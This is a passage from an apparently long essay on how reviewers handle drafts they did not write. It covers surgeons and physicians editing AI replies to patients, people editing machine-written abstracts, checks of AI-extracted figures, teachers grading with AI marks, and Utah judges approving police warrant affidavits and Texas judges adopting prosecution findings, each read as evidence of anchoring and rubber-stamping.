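The surgeons did correct plain mistakes. One draft said that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye, and a surgeon changed the answer to say that they do. But another surgeon, who would have told a patient to wait two weeks before taking a head bath, left in the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". With a draft in front of him, he only had to decide whether one week was bad enough to change. A reviewer may be quite aware of this form of anchoring.

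The timings help to explain why a surgeon might settle for this. Surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 to deal with a draft, but 50 when they edited the draft, so almost all the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. In a third version of the task, surgeons told the model what to change instead, and the answers they revised this way took 85 seconds. An organisation that expects drafts to save time is therefore relying on its staff to leave most of them unchanged, which is sensible only if most of them are right.

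The drafts still seem to have improved the answers. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was written, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful and seven of the directly edited ones. They also gave the edited answers higher marks for accuracy and completeness. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, which must have lowered their marks for completeness, but unaided physicians do make mistakes too. The drafts partly changed the kind of mistake, since a surgeon writing alone would not have told the patient one week when he believed it should be two.

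### Omissions in replies and clinical notes

General advice about stomach viruses may be true, so a physician will notice what is missing from the draft about the child with ketoacidosis only if she asks what else could explain the symptoms. She has to do the diagnostic work that the draft appears to have done already. A wrong medicine name is easier to check because it appears in the draft and she can compare it with the record.

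Physicians can still miss errors that are easier to catch. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the medicine name and the vaccination advice, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. With so few physicians and only four errors, the simulation can't establish that omissions are harder to catch.

Drafts also leave out questions. Across their datasets, Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and about medicines in 30%. Small models without special instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts and about medicines in 5%. The models' drafts contained a medical assessment in 89% of cases, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer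 could spend a long time editing the dietary advice without thinking to ask about pregnancy.

The Indian surgeons rarely added anything when they edited drafts directly; Sharma and colleagues counted 14 additions, 39 deletions and 27 substitutions. The drafts were long, so there was more to cut than to add, but the surgeons also described editing differently from writing. One said that when writing from scratch she always wondered, "Am I forgetting something?" When editing, the surgeons focused on scanning the text for problems. Writing from scratch seems to prompt a search for omissions that a finished-looking draft may not prompt.

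Clinical notes raise the same problem when software records a consultation and turns the transcript into a draft note for the clinician to review and approve. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of such tools and related systems. It repeats the error rates from the count by Asgari and colleagues, in which omissions were more common than inventions. It also reports that about 44% of the invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

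Multiplying these shares by the overall rates gives serious omissions at about 0.58% of transcript sentences and serious inventions at about 0.65% of note sentences. A transcript usually has many more sentences than the note made from it, so serious omissions probably outnumber serious inventions.

O'Kane and colleagues report that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often writes an incorrect word, which a reviewer can notice. They also report that in direct comparisons, AI systems left out less than clinicians did but invented more. An incomplete draft may therefore still be more complete than the note a busy clinician would have written.

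The risk extends to drafted reports on medical images. In a dental study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, AI-generated reports on X-rays were shorter than students' reports and contained fewer diagnostic findings. The dentist who signs such a report will find a missing diagnosis only by rereading the image, including the areas that the report doesn't mention.

### How replying to a patient differs from deciding a case

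A physician who dislikes a draft can easily write a new reply. In the Dutch hospital, replies written from scratch had a median length of 34 words. An appeals officer who rejects a draft has to rewrite a three-page decision, so she will probably keep many drafts that a physician would discard, and will have to catch a larger share of the wrong ones in review. The low rates of use in New York and at Stanford are therefore no reason to expect officials to be as selective.

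Physicians also often know the patient. One of the Indian surgeons said he would answer a question about swimming differently for a patient from the countryside, who might swim in a borewell, than for one from the city, who might swim in a pool. Such knowledge helps a reviewer notice what a draft leaves out. The officer in the disability appeal knows the claimant mainly through the file, and if she reads the draft first, her first impression of the claimant comes from it. Biro's physicians answered fictitious messages, so in this respect the simulation resembles casework more than the live records do.

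Mistakes in a message may also be easier to correct. A patient who gets an unhelpful answer about hair washing can write again the same day, while a claimant who gets a wrong decision may have to bring another appeal. But a patient with a blood clot may not have time to write again.

The Indian surgeons disagreed about whether answers should be uniform. Some wanted to tailor each answer to the patient, while one pointed out that a hospital would want all its surgeons to give the same advice about when to come back after an operation. A benefits agency has a stronger reason to want consistency, because people in the same circumstances should get the same decision. But consistency is useful only if the drafts follow a sound standard. The surgeon was right to leave the draft's advice on head baths alone if the hospital had a guideline of one week, but if the figure came only from the model,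 nobody at the hospital had chosen it before he accepted it.

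## What editors and checkers leave unchanged in machine-written text

For each wrong reply in Biro's simulation, at least four physicians edited the text but sent it with the mistake still in it. Studies of how people revise drafts still often measure the amount of editing, because software can count it.

The usual measure of how much an editor changed is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "can stand" to "cannot stand" takes three edits and could reverse the result of the disability appeal, while changing "approximately" to "about" takes ten and doesn't change the meaning. A keystroke log is more detailed because it records every insertion and deletion with its time, including wording the editor tried and abandoned. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026)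 draws on research into correcting machine translations to note that a small change can take a lot of judgment and a large one can be mechanical.

Neither edit distance nor acceptance rate measures reading, so a small edit distance or a high acceptance rate may mean either that the draft was good or that the reviewer was careless. A keystroke log might show a longer pause for a careful reviewer, but it wouldn't show what she did during the pause.

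### Editing abstracts without knowing who wrote them

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) compared how people edit human and machine text. The researchers chose 45 computer science papers from 2024 and had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each. They then asked 297 people, most of them students, to edit three abstracts each for an imaginary conference, with an extract from the paper alongside. Each person edited either the published human abstracts or the GPT-4o versions, and the researchers told only some of them which.

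The editors received $15 for taking part and another $15 if one of their abstracts, picked at random, was accepted. Three reviewers with relevant training compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing where it came from, and at least two had to accept it.

| Abstract | Average edit distance, source hidden | Average edit distance, source disclosed | Accepted, source hidden | Accepted, source disclosed |
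|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 310 | 248 | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 245 | 211 | 70.6% | 77.3% |

In Hazra and colleagues' regression, people who didn't know the source edited about 63 fewer characters in machine-written abstracts than in human-written ones. When they knew the source, the difference fell to 37 characters, which could have been due to chance. It shrank mainly because people edited human text less once they knew a person had written it. They edited the machine text slightly less too, if anything. Hazra and colleagues suggest that disclosure works as a social signal, which may make people reluctant to rewrite a colleague's work.

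The lighter editing could mean that GPT-4o's abstracts needed less work. Editors rated them more readable than the human ones (73 out of 100, against 68) and changed less of the abstracts they found readable. Reviewers also accepted both kinds at similar rates. But editors with doctorates changed the machine text more than the human text. Hazra and colleagues think that experienced writers recognise the quirks of machine prose, while others mistake its smoothness for quality.

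The acceptance rates can't show which explanation is right, because the scoring rewarded visible changes. An abstract counted as accepted only if the reviewer scored it above 50, and 50 meant it was as good as the published version. A human abstract that the editor left unchanged was identical to the published version, so it should have scored exactly 50 and failed. The experiment shows that people change less of a machine-written text when they don't know its source, but it can't show that they miss more of its mistakes, because the researchers planted no errors.

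### What the keystrokes add

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They dropped 22 sessions in which the editor seemed to have used AI, leaving 869 logs with 236,033 edits. They grouped the edits into bursts, runs of edits in one place without a long pause, and sorted the bursts by whether they added text, removed it, replaced a phrase or restructured one or more sentences.

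A passage's quality before a burst of editing explained 8.5% of the variation in how much the burst improved it, while its source explained only 0.4%. This suggests that editors respond mostly to weaknesses in the text. Some of the pattern is probably regression to the mean, though, since a passage with an unusually low score tends to score higher after almost any change. The same effect may help explain the finding that editors made the best passages slightly worse.

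Editors with a master's degree or higher edited an abstract differently once they were told who had written it. When they learned that a machine had written it, restructuring fell by 16.1 percentage points and substitution rose by 18.8. When they learned that a person had written it, restructuring rose by 11.1 points and substitution fell by 17.7. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. These editors replaced words in the labelled machine text but mostly kept its structure. If a draft opened with doubts about the claimant, an appeals officer who edited the same way might soften the phrasing but leave the doubts at the top.

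GPT-4o's abstracts had clearer sentences than the human-written ones, but the sentences were less well connected. Both differences remained after editing. Weak coherence is hard to repair by substituting phrases, and it may also be hard to notice when each sentence reads well.

### Gaps and subtle errors in audio description

Do and colleagues studied 30 beginners who wrote audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Each participant wrote some descriptions from scratch and edited two kinds of AI draft, one generated from a bare instruction to describe the scene and a better one generated from a prompt containing professional guidelines.

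Better drafts saved participants time and effort, while worse ones led to more deletion and major rewriting, so the amount of editing partly reflected the quality of the draft. Participants also added missing information and adjusted the timing of the narration. But the draft's wording could anchor their edits, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies. Because the study had 30 participants, all beginners, it is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they occur.

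These beginners filled gaps, while the eye surgeons who edited answers for patients rarely added anything. The beginners probably noticed what was missing because they had to watch the video to fit the narration to it. An appeals officer can finish editing a draft without reading the whole case file, and so may not notice what the draft leaves out.

### Checking figures when the errors are known

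In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven answers, where four of the figures were wrong.

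The first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the remaining seven. Early errors didn't make workers more careful, perhaps because those who missed them had no reason to think less of the AI. Three correct figures didn't make workers careless either, but that is a much weaker test of complacency than months of good drafts.

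Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more of the wrong figures than the other workers did, but they also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, although the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Because only three of the seven figures were correct, a real gain of two points would mean that the share of correct figures rejected fell by more than 4.7 points, enough to also offset the extra wrong figures missed.

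When most drafts are correct, wrongful overrides have a greater effect on overall accuracy, so the same changes would raise it further. An agency could make disagreement more laborious, see its accuracy improve and not notice that its officials were catching fewer wrong drafts. Typing a number is also much less work than rewriting a three-page decision.

Among the 1,230 workers who had completed a questionnaire a week earlier, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics missed fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. However, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, so the task favoured suspicion, just as the Los Angeles experiment favoured trust. Where 95% of drafts are right, the same sceptics might introduce more errors than they correct. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes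 at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

Workers caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They corrected 82% of figures with errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% when spotting the error required applying a definition from the bottom of the screen. One figure was correct, but recognizing this required understanding a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

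The workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no consistent difference. Beck and colleagues think this suggests the workers were already trying. If so, asking for more effort would do little about errors that people must apply a rule to spot, as they must in most casework.

### Harsh errors and lenient ones

None of these studies shows whether reviewers treat an error against someone differently from an error in their favour. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. For others, only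 one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system, and each teacher then gave their own mark.

The table gives the average gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

| Error in the suggested mark | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
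| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

In a regression that controls for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label made the gap for harsh marks 0.30 points (22%) larger. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A test that combined both groups, however, found that the label's effect depended on whether the error was harsh or lenient.

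The experiment supports the claim that teachers corrected a harsh error less when they thought a machine had made it. It does not show that they let harsh AI marks through more readily than lenient ones. Under both labels, teachers' marks stayed further from the fair mark, on average, when the error was lenient.

This matters for drafts that can refuse someone a benefit, because an average catch rate can hide a difference between wrong refusals and wrong awards. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 drafts include 50 wrong refusals and 50 wrong awards, and that officers catch 30% of the refusals and 50% of the awards. They catch 40% of the errors overall but sign 35 wrong refusals and 25 wrong awards, an imbalance that wasn't in the drafts. Reviewers in a real agency might lean the other way. A claimant who is wrongly refused must appeal or go without the money, while someone with a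 wrong award has little reason to complain. If officers respond to labels as the teachers did, replacing a human drafter with a model would let more wrong refusals through even if the model made no more errors than the person.

It is less clear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues argue that harshness made the AI seem competent, so teachers deferred to it. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the marks were harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so they may have rated ability partly to justify their choices.

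Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". She was comparing the whole group's opinion of AI with its behaviour, while Beck and colleagues compared sceptical workers with trusting ones. Her remark need not contradict their finding about sceptics, because teachers could defer to AI on average even if the most distrustful among them corrected the most.

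Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from the list of correct answers, yet the average teacher's mark was still well over a point off. An official judging a claimant's credibility has no such list, which might make her rely more on the draft or more on her own judgment.

### Length, stated confidence and polish

A smooth draft is often also a better draft, so testing the effect of fluency requires experiments that change how a text reads but not whether it is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this for length and stated confidence. They had models explain the same answer in nine ways, combining one of three openings ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long versions typically ran 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. In all, 179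 people without specialist knowledge estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

Readers believed an answer more when the model's text expressed certainty about it, and this effect was strong for all three models tested. They also believed an answer more when it came with an explanation, and more still when the explanation was long. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, a reader of long explanations would rate the right answer higher 54% of the time, and a reader who saw no explanation would do so 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

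A model's stated confidence can also help readers. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The readers' own final answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve, presumably because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted with a better one. An appeals officer who doubts a paragraph, however, can check the case file.

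Other experiments also find that an AI's stated confidence affects people, though some find only a small effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that fact-checkers put in less effort when an AI prediction was confident, although they gave AI predictions too little weight overall. If reviewers of drafts behave the same way, a confident tone could lead them to check less and catch fewer errors.

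The evidence on length is more mixed. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found that longer explanations made people better at detecting a system's errors when they read the explanations on a screen, but worse when they heard them. Longer text may help only when it gives the reader something to check. The effect of length is also hard to separate from the effect of giving reasons. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students diagnostic advice with or without an explanation. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. On those figures, explanations raise overall accuracy as long as the advice is right more than about 52% of the time, but they still make wrong advice more harmful.

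Wrong answers can also be more plausible than right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. When the model gave no explanations or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones, and spent less time on the wrong ones. The paper attributes this to the choice of difficult questions and warns against generalising from it. Similar cases do come up in casework, though, when a draft adopts the obvious but mistaken reading of a rule.

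The evidence that polish itself hides errors is weaker than the evidence on stated confidence. Hazra's experiment found a correlation between readability and lighter editing, but the more readable abstracts may have needed fewer changes. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of chatbots with different degrees of warmth and personal tailoring, found that neither the length nor the readability of the answers predicted how far they persuaded people. But length and readability both varied with warmth and tailoring, so the study can't isolate the effect of either. A more direct test would put the same error into a smooth and a clumsy version of one decision and count how many officials find it in each.

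## Judges who approve papers written by police and prosecutors

Judges have long signed documents written by others, as when a police officer applies for a search warrant or a prosecutor submits a ruling for signature. These approvals show what trained decision-makers do with a finished text when no machine is involved. If judges also sign quickly and change little, automation bias can't fully explain rubber-stamping.

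### Three minutes for a search warrant

In the United States, police generally need a judge's approval to search a home or a phone. The officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it establishes probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect the search to find evidence of a crime. The person whose home or phone would be searched usually doesn't know about the application and can't respond to it.

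De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, analysed 33,465 applications that went through Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. More than 3,200 officers wrote the applications, and nearly 120 judges reviewed them. The officer chooses a template that supplies the standard wording, then adds the facts, his qualifications and what he wants to search or seize. The judge on duty receives an alert and opens the affidavit. If she approves it, she sends back a warrant that the system has mostly filled in.

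The system records to the second when the judge opens the affidavit and when she decides. The table gives the time between the two in minutes and seconds.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
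| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Judges approved just over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% in the end, excluding those that were withdrawn. They dealt with 3,684 applications, about one in nine, in a minute or less. These times are upper limits, because the clock kept running if the judge stopped to answer the phone.

Warrant reviews were already quick before electronic forms. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings in 1980 and measured a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

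Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, even though a judge can deny a warrant as soon as she finds one requirement missing but has to check all of them before granting it. The researchers infer that judges open an affidavit expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks wrong. Denials could also take longer because borderline cases are harder and because a judge who denies a warrant has to give a reason.

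### Review time and the length of the affidavit

If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take longer to review. De Figueiredo and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of words in an approved affidavit and the time the judge spent on it (0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was just as weak (0.066) when they used a language model to isolate the passages that state the facts. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that this "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading".

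The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because extreme review times can hide a relationship that holds for ordinary reviews. A few affidavits stayed open for hours, and the longest approval left in the data took 43 hours, presumably because the judge opened the file and went away. The researchers describe review times with medians to limit the effect of such outliers, but a standard correlation is sensitive to them.

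Their own figures for different crimes suggest that length did matter. The table covers affidavits that mention only one category of crime, except drug crimes, which had just 31 affidavits. The last column is the median length divided by the median time, so it is only a rough guide to pace.

| Crime | Approved warrants | Median length (words) | Median review time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
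| Motor vehicle | 6,246 | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 593 | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 702 | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 2,754 | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 968 | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Affidavits about vice were a little more than twice as long as those about motor vehicles, and judges spent almost twice as long on them. Length may not be the cause, since most of the motor vehicle warrants were requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, which are simple as well as short. Among the other four categories, times rose only slightly with length. But a regression that controlled for the type of crime, the judge, the district and the time of day found that 600 extra words added about a minute. An average adult takes two and a half minutes to read 600 words of non-fiction. Judges therefore seem to have spent more time on longer affidavits, but not enough to read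 all the extra text at an ordinary speed.

A judge may not need to read all of an affidavit. The median affidavit had 979 words, but only about 465 stated facts, and the rest was standard wording, the officer's qualifications and similar material. At the average adult's reading speed of 238 words a minute, 465 words take just under two minutes, which leaves almost a minute of the median approval time for deciding and issuing the warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. This may well be true, but a judge could skim an affidavit and still read the facts in it.

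The fastest reviews are much harder to defend. The researchers looked separately at 1,863 warrants that judges approved within a minute, excluding resubmissions and routine drunk-driving cases. These affidavits were no shorter than the others. They had a median of 438 words of facts and a median review time of 43 seconds, or about 600 words a minute, which is roughly the speed at which people scan a page for a particular word. One judge approved a no-knock search at night in 46 seconds, too little time to read the officer's detailed justification of nearly 2,700 words.

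Some of these judges may have just read nearly the same text. Police who investigate a group of suspects often submit one affidavit for each, changing little more than the name, and about 37% of the minute-long approvals were for affidavits nearly identical to another in the data. Repetition doesn't explain why approvals were generally so fast, though. When the researchers removed every affidavit that closely matched another, the median approval time fell slightly, from 2:50 to about 2:39. Leaving out drunk-driving cases raised it only to 3:11, and leaving out resubmissions, to 2:53.

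### What the approval rate leaves open

Like the acceptance rate for model-written drafts, the approval rate doesn't show what share of inadequate affidavits the judges caught, because nobody knows how many fell short of probable cause. Judges denied about 6.4% of first submissions. Assuming every denial was right, they caught about 80% of the inadequate affidavits if 8% of submissions were inadequate, and about 32% if 20% were.

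Most affidavits are likely to pass because probable cause is a low standard. In two surveys that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, judges put it at about 45% and 50% certainty on average. Officers also have a strong incentive to learn what judges accept, since a denial delays the investigation and a defective warrant may lead a court to exclude the evidence later. As officers learn, the approval rate will rise even if judges review as strictly as before.

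The 98% figure also overstates the judges' leniency because it includes applications they first denied and later approved, often presumably after the officer had supplied what was missing. When a denial leads to a better affidavit, the review has worked, so the approval rate on first submission is the fairer measure.

But officers can learn which judges to approach as well as what to write. Several told the researchers that they often waited for a more favourable judge to come on duty before submitting an application. A high approval rate could therefore mean that officers write good affidavits or that they take weak ones to lenient judges.

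The differences between judges are more informative. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80%, and the slowest took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. The researchers had to infer from duty rotas which judge had denied each application, so the judges' individual approval rates are approximate. Still, if judges in a district received broadly similar affidavits, the strict judges were refusing good applications, the lenient judges were approving bad ones, or both. The officers' habit of waiting for a favourable judge would tend to hide part of this difference, because it would send weak applications to the judges most likely to approve them.

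These differences also make it unlikely that every judge was rubber-stamping, since judges who ignored the content would refuse warrants at more similar rates. Professional background seems to have played some part, as former prosecutors were less likely to approve a warrant than other judges, although one might expect them to side with the police. They may have learned as prosecutors how warrants fail, but the study can't establish that this is the reason.

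To look for mistakes, the researchers read 231 approved warrants chosen at random, along with 40 of those approved within a minute. They found that judges had approved several with little or no basis for the search. In one case, officers who had found a stolen gun under a passenger's seat got permission to take DNA from two suspects without explaining what the DNA would show. Another warrant let police search everyone living in a house because of evidence about one internet subscriber. The researchers don't report how many of the 231 warrants were defective, so a catch rate can't be calculated from their article.

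An error in a draft can pass into an official order. A police officer who wanted to search a phone entered "a rose gold iPhone" in the field for the place to be searched. His statement of the facts named a person, but the judge, who took 39 seconds, seems to have reused the officer's entries unchanged. The warrant named nobody, so on its face it allowed the officer to seize any rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The mistake was probably harmless. A judge could have found it by comparing the facts with the order, whereas the officer in the disability appeal could have found the missing letter only by reading beyond the draft.

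Workload explains part of the haste. Judges in Utah review search warrants during "Signing Week", when they also handle arrest warrants, protective orders, bail decisions and first court appearances. Some requests arrive late at night, and some are urgent because a drunk driver's blood alcohol falls while the judge reads. Quick review is understandable in these conditions, but a tired judge with ten other decisions waiting is more likely to miss a mistake.

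The judges seem not to have known how fast they were. When the researchers discussed the results with judges, many were shocked that any review could take less than a minute. Judges also get little feedback that might correct this impression, because they seldom learn whether a search found anything and courts rarely revisit the decision. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69% of cases.

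### Findings written by the prosecution in Harris County

In Harris County, Texas, the prosecution usually wrote the ruling on a prisoner's last challenges to a death sentence. Such a ruling is much closer to a drafted decision with reasons than a warrant is, because a warrant is a short order that permits a search.

A prisoner can challenge a conviction after the trial and first appeal, in what lawyers call a post-conviction or habeas case. The Innocence Project explains that the prisoner's lawyers present new evidence to a trial judge, who decides whether it justifies a new trial. The judge records her conclusions about the evidence as findings of fact. Both sides can propose findings for her to adopt, much as a model might propose a decision to an appeals officer, although the two sides, unlike the model, are trying to win.

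Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018), in *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, compared the findings that prosecutors proposed in Harris County death penalty cases with those that the judges signed. They reviewed 199 cases, according to Techdirt's *In Harris County, Texas, The Death Penalty Is Applied With A Judicial Rubber Stamp* (2018). Criminal Legal News reports in *Texas Courts Rubber Stamp Post-Conviction Fact Findings in Death Penalty Cases* that judges adopted 96% of the 21,275 individual findings word for word. In most cases, the judge signed the prosecution's document without deleting "proposed" from the heading.

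Accounts of the study differ on what the 96% refers to. Criminal Legal News applies it both to individual findings and to whole proceedings, while the Death Penalty Information Center applies it to cases in which the two sides disagreed about the facts. If judges adopted 96% of the individual findings, they could still have rewritten a few important ones in many cases. But if they adopted the prosecution's findings in 96% of the disputed cases, they departed from its account in very few of them.

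A high rate of agreement doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because most challenges of this kind might fail even before a careful judge. The uncorrected headings are better evidence, but they show only that nobody edited the document, since a judge could have read every page and overlooked the title. The most serious evidence is findings that were demonstrably wrong. Techdirt reports that eight of the county's courts never rejected the state's conclusions, even when the record "plainly contradicted" them. Rubber-stamping would produce this pattern, but a handful of bad cases can't show how often judges missed such errors.

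Judges in more than one county have adopted findings written by prosecutors. The Death Penalty Information Center says the judge in a prisoner named Castillo's case changed only the signature line of the prosecution's findings, and didn't let the defence propose its own or respond. In Doyle Hamm's case in Alabama, the state attorney general's office wrote an 89-page order, which the court adopted word for word one business day after receiving it. At 250 words a page, a judge could read it in about an hour and a half, so the date alone doesn't prove that nobody read it, but checking it against the evidence in a capital case would take far longer.

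### Why courts accept borrowed findings

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a case about sex discrimination in hiring, the US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt the winning side's proposed findings verbatim. But it held that the findings still belong to the court, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous.

The details of that case make the ruling easier to defend. The trial judge first wrote a short memorandum setting out whom he believed and why, and then asked the winning side's lawyer for a fuller version. The other side had a chance to object, and the judge's final findings differed from the lawyer's draft. The judge had therefore reached his own view before he saw the draft. A judge who starts from the prosecution's findings has no such protection against anchoring, and no one can tell from her signature whether she formed her own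 view first.

This difference matters more because appeal courts defer to a trial judge's findings. They do so largely because she has heard the witnesses and weighed the evidence herself. The Death Penalty Information Center points out that once she signs the prosecution's findings, they become the court's own, and later courts must defer to them. If she never weighed the evidence, those courts are in effect deferring to the prosecution.

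### One draft or two

In both Utah and Harris County, judges knew that the person who wrote the draft wanted a particular outcome. This gave them a reason to be suspicious that an appeals officer may lack when her own agency's software supplies the draft. Many judges still signed quickly or copied the text, so knowing that a draft is partisan evidently doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will check it closely.

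The judge in Utah hears only from the police, so she has to work out for herself what the affidavit leaves out. Judges in Harris County could also see the other side, which is the obvious remedy, but on the reported figures they seldom departed from the prosecution's account. They had the prisoner's petition and, where the defence submitted them, a competing set of findings, so they could check any disagreements against the record.

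The defence's draft should also have made it easier for judges to disagree with the prosecution, because they could sign it instead of writing their own findings. An appeals officer who rejects a model's draft has to write a new decision. So when the defence had supplied a draft, the effort of rewriting can't fully explain why judges kept choosing the prosecution's version. It may explain why they rarely combined the two, since they would have had to write the combined version themselves.

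The comparison can't show that an opposing draft is useless. Nobody has measured how the same judges would have ruled without one, and the two settings differ in many other ways. Texas elects its trial judges, and de Figueiredo and colleagues cite several studies in which judges became harsher towards defendants as an election approached. A judge who doesn't want to be seen helping a condemned prisoner may prefer the prosecution's draft however good the defence's is. A benefits official with no similar reason to prefer one outcome might make better use of a second draft.

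## Court reviewers given recommendations linked to the evidence

A default judgment is a ruling against someone who didn't respond to a lawsuit, and it can let a creditor take money from that person's wages. The court hears only from the person who sued, just as a judge reviewing a search warrant hears from only one side. Researchers at Stanford built a tool that helps court staff in Los Angeles find defects in these unopposed claims. For each legal requirement, it gives the reviewer a recommendation with quotations from the creditor's documents. The experiment with the tool is strong evidence that a language model can improve review.

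### Why courts miss defects in unopposed claims

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues report in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* that defendants respond in less than 9% of debt collection cases in California. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court may have little to test the claim against. *THE COST OF STAYING SILENT*, a blog post by the law firm Troutman Amin, describes a federal case in which a company never answered a claim about two unsolicited phone calls. The court took the plaintiff's allegations as true, acknowledged that it was unclear whether the facts were in dispute, and ordered the company to pay $1,667.69.

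California requires more of debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and sue to collect them. They must meet roughly a dozen requirements and cannot get a default judgment if they fail any one. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court receive as many as 30,000 debt collection requests a year and have about four minutes for each, though a typical file has about 55 pages. The staff have to find problems themselves, such as a debt that is too old or an amount that is wrong, because there is no defendant to point them out.

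*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a revised version of the Stanford paper, reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. It found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% because of a major defect, reduced the amount in 10%, and required the creditor to amend its papers first in 32%. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had a major defect.

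Court staff may not know how much they miss. In a small Debt Collection Lab survey of California court personnel, only a minority thought default judgments against consumers were a problem in their court.

### How the assistant finds and quotes its evidence

The assistant checks seven requirements and splits most of them into smaller questions. For the age of the debt, it checks whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, whether the evidence supports that date, and whether the creditor sued within four years of it. The requirement fails if any answer is no.

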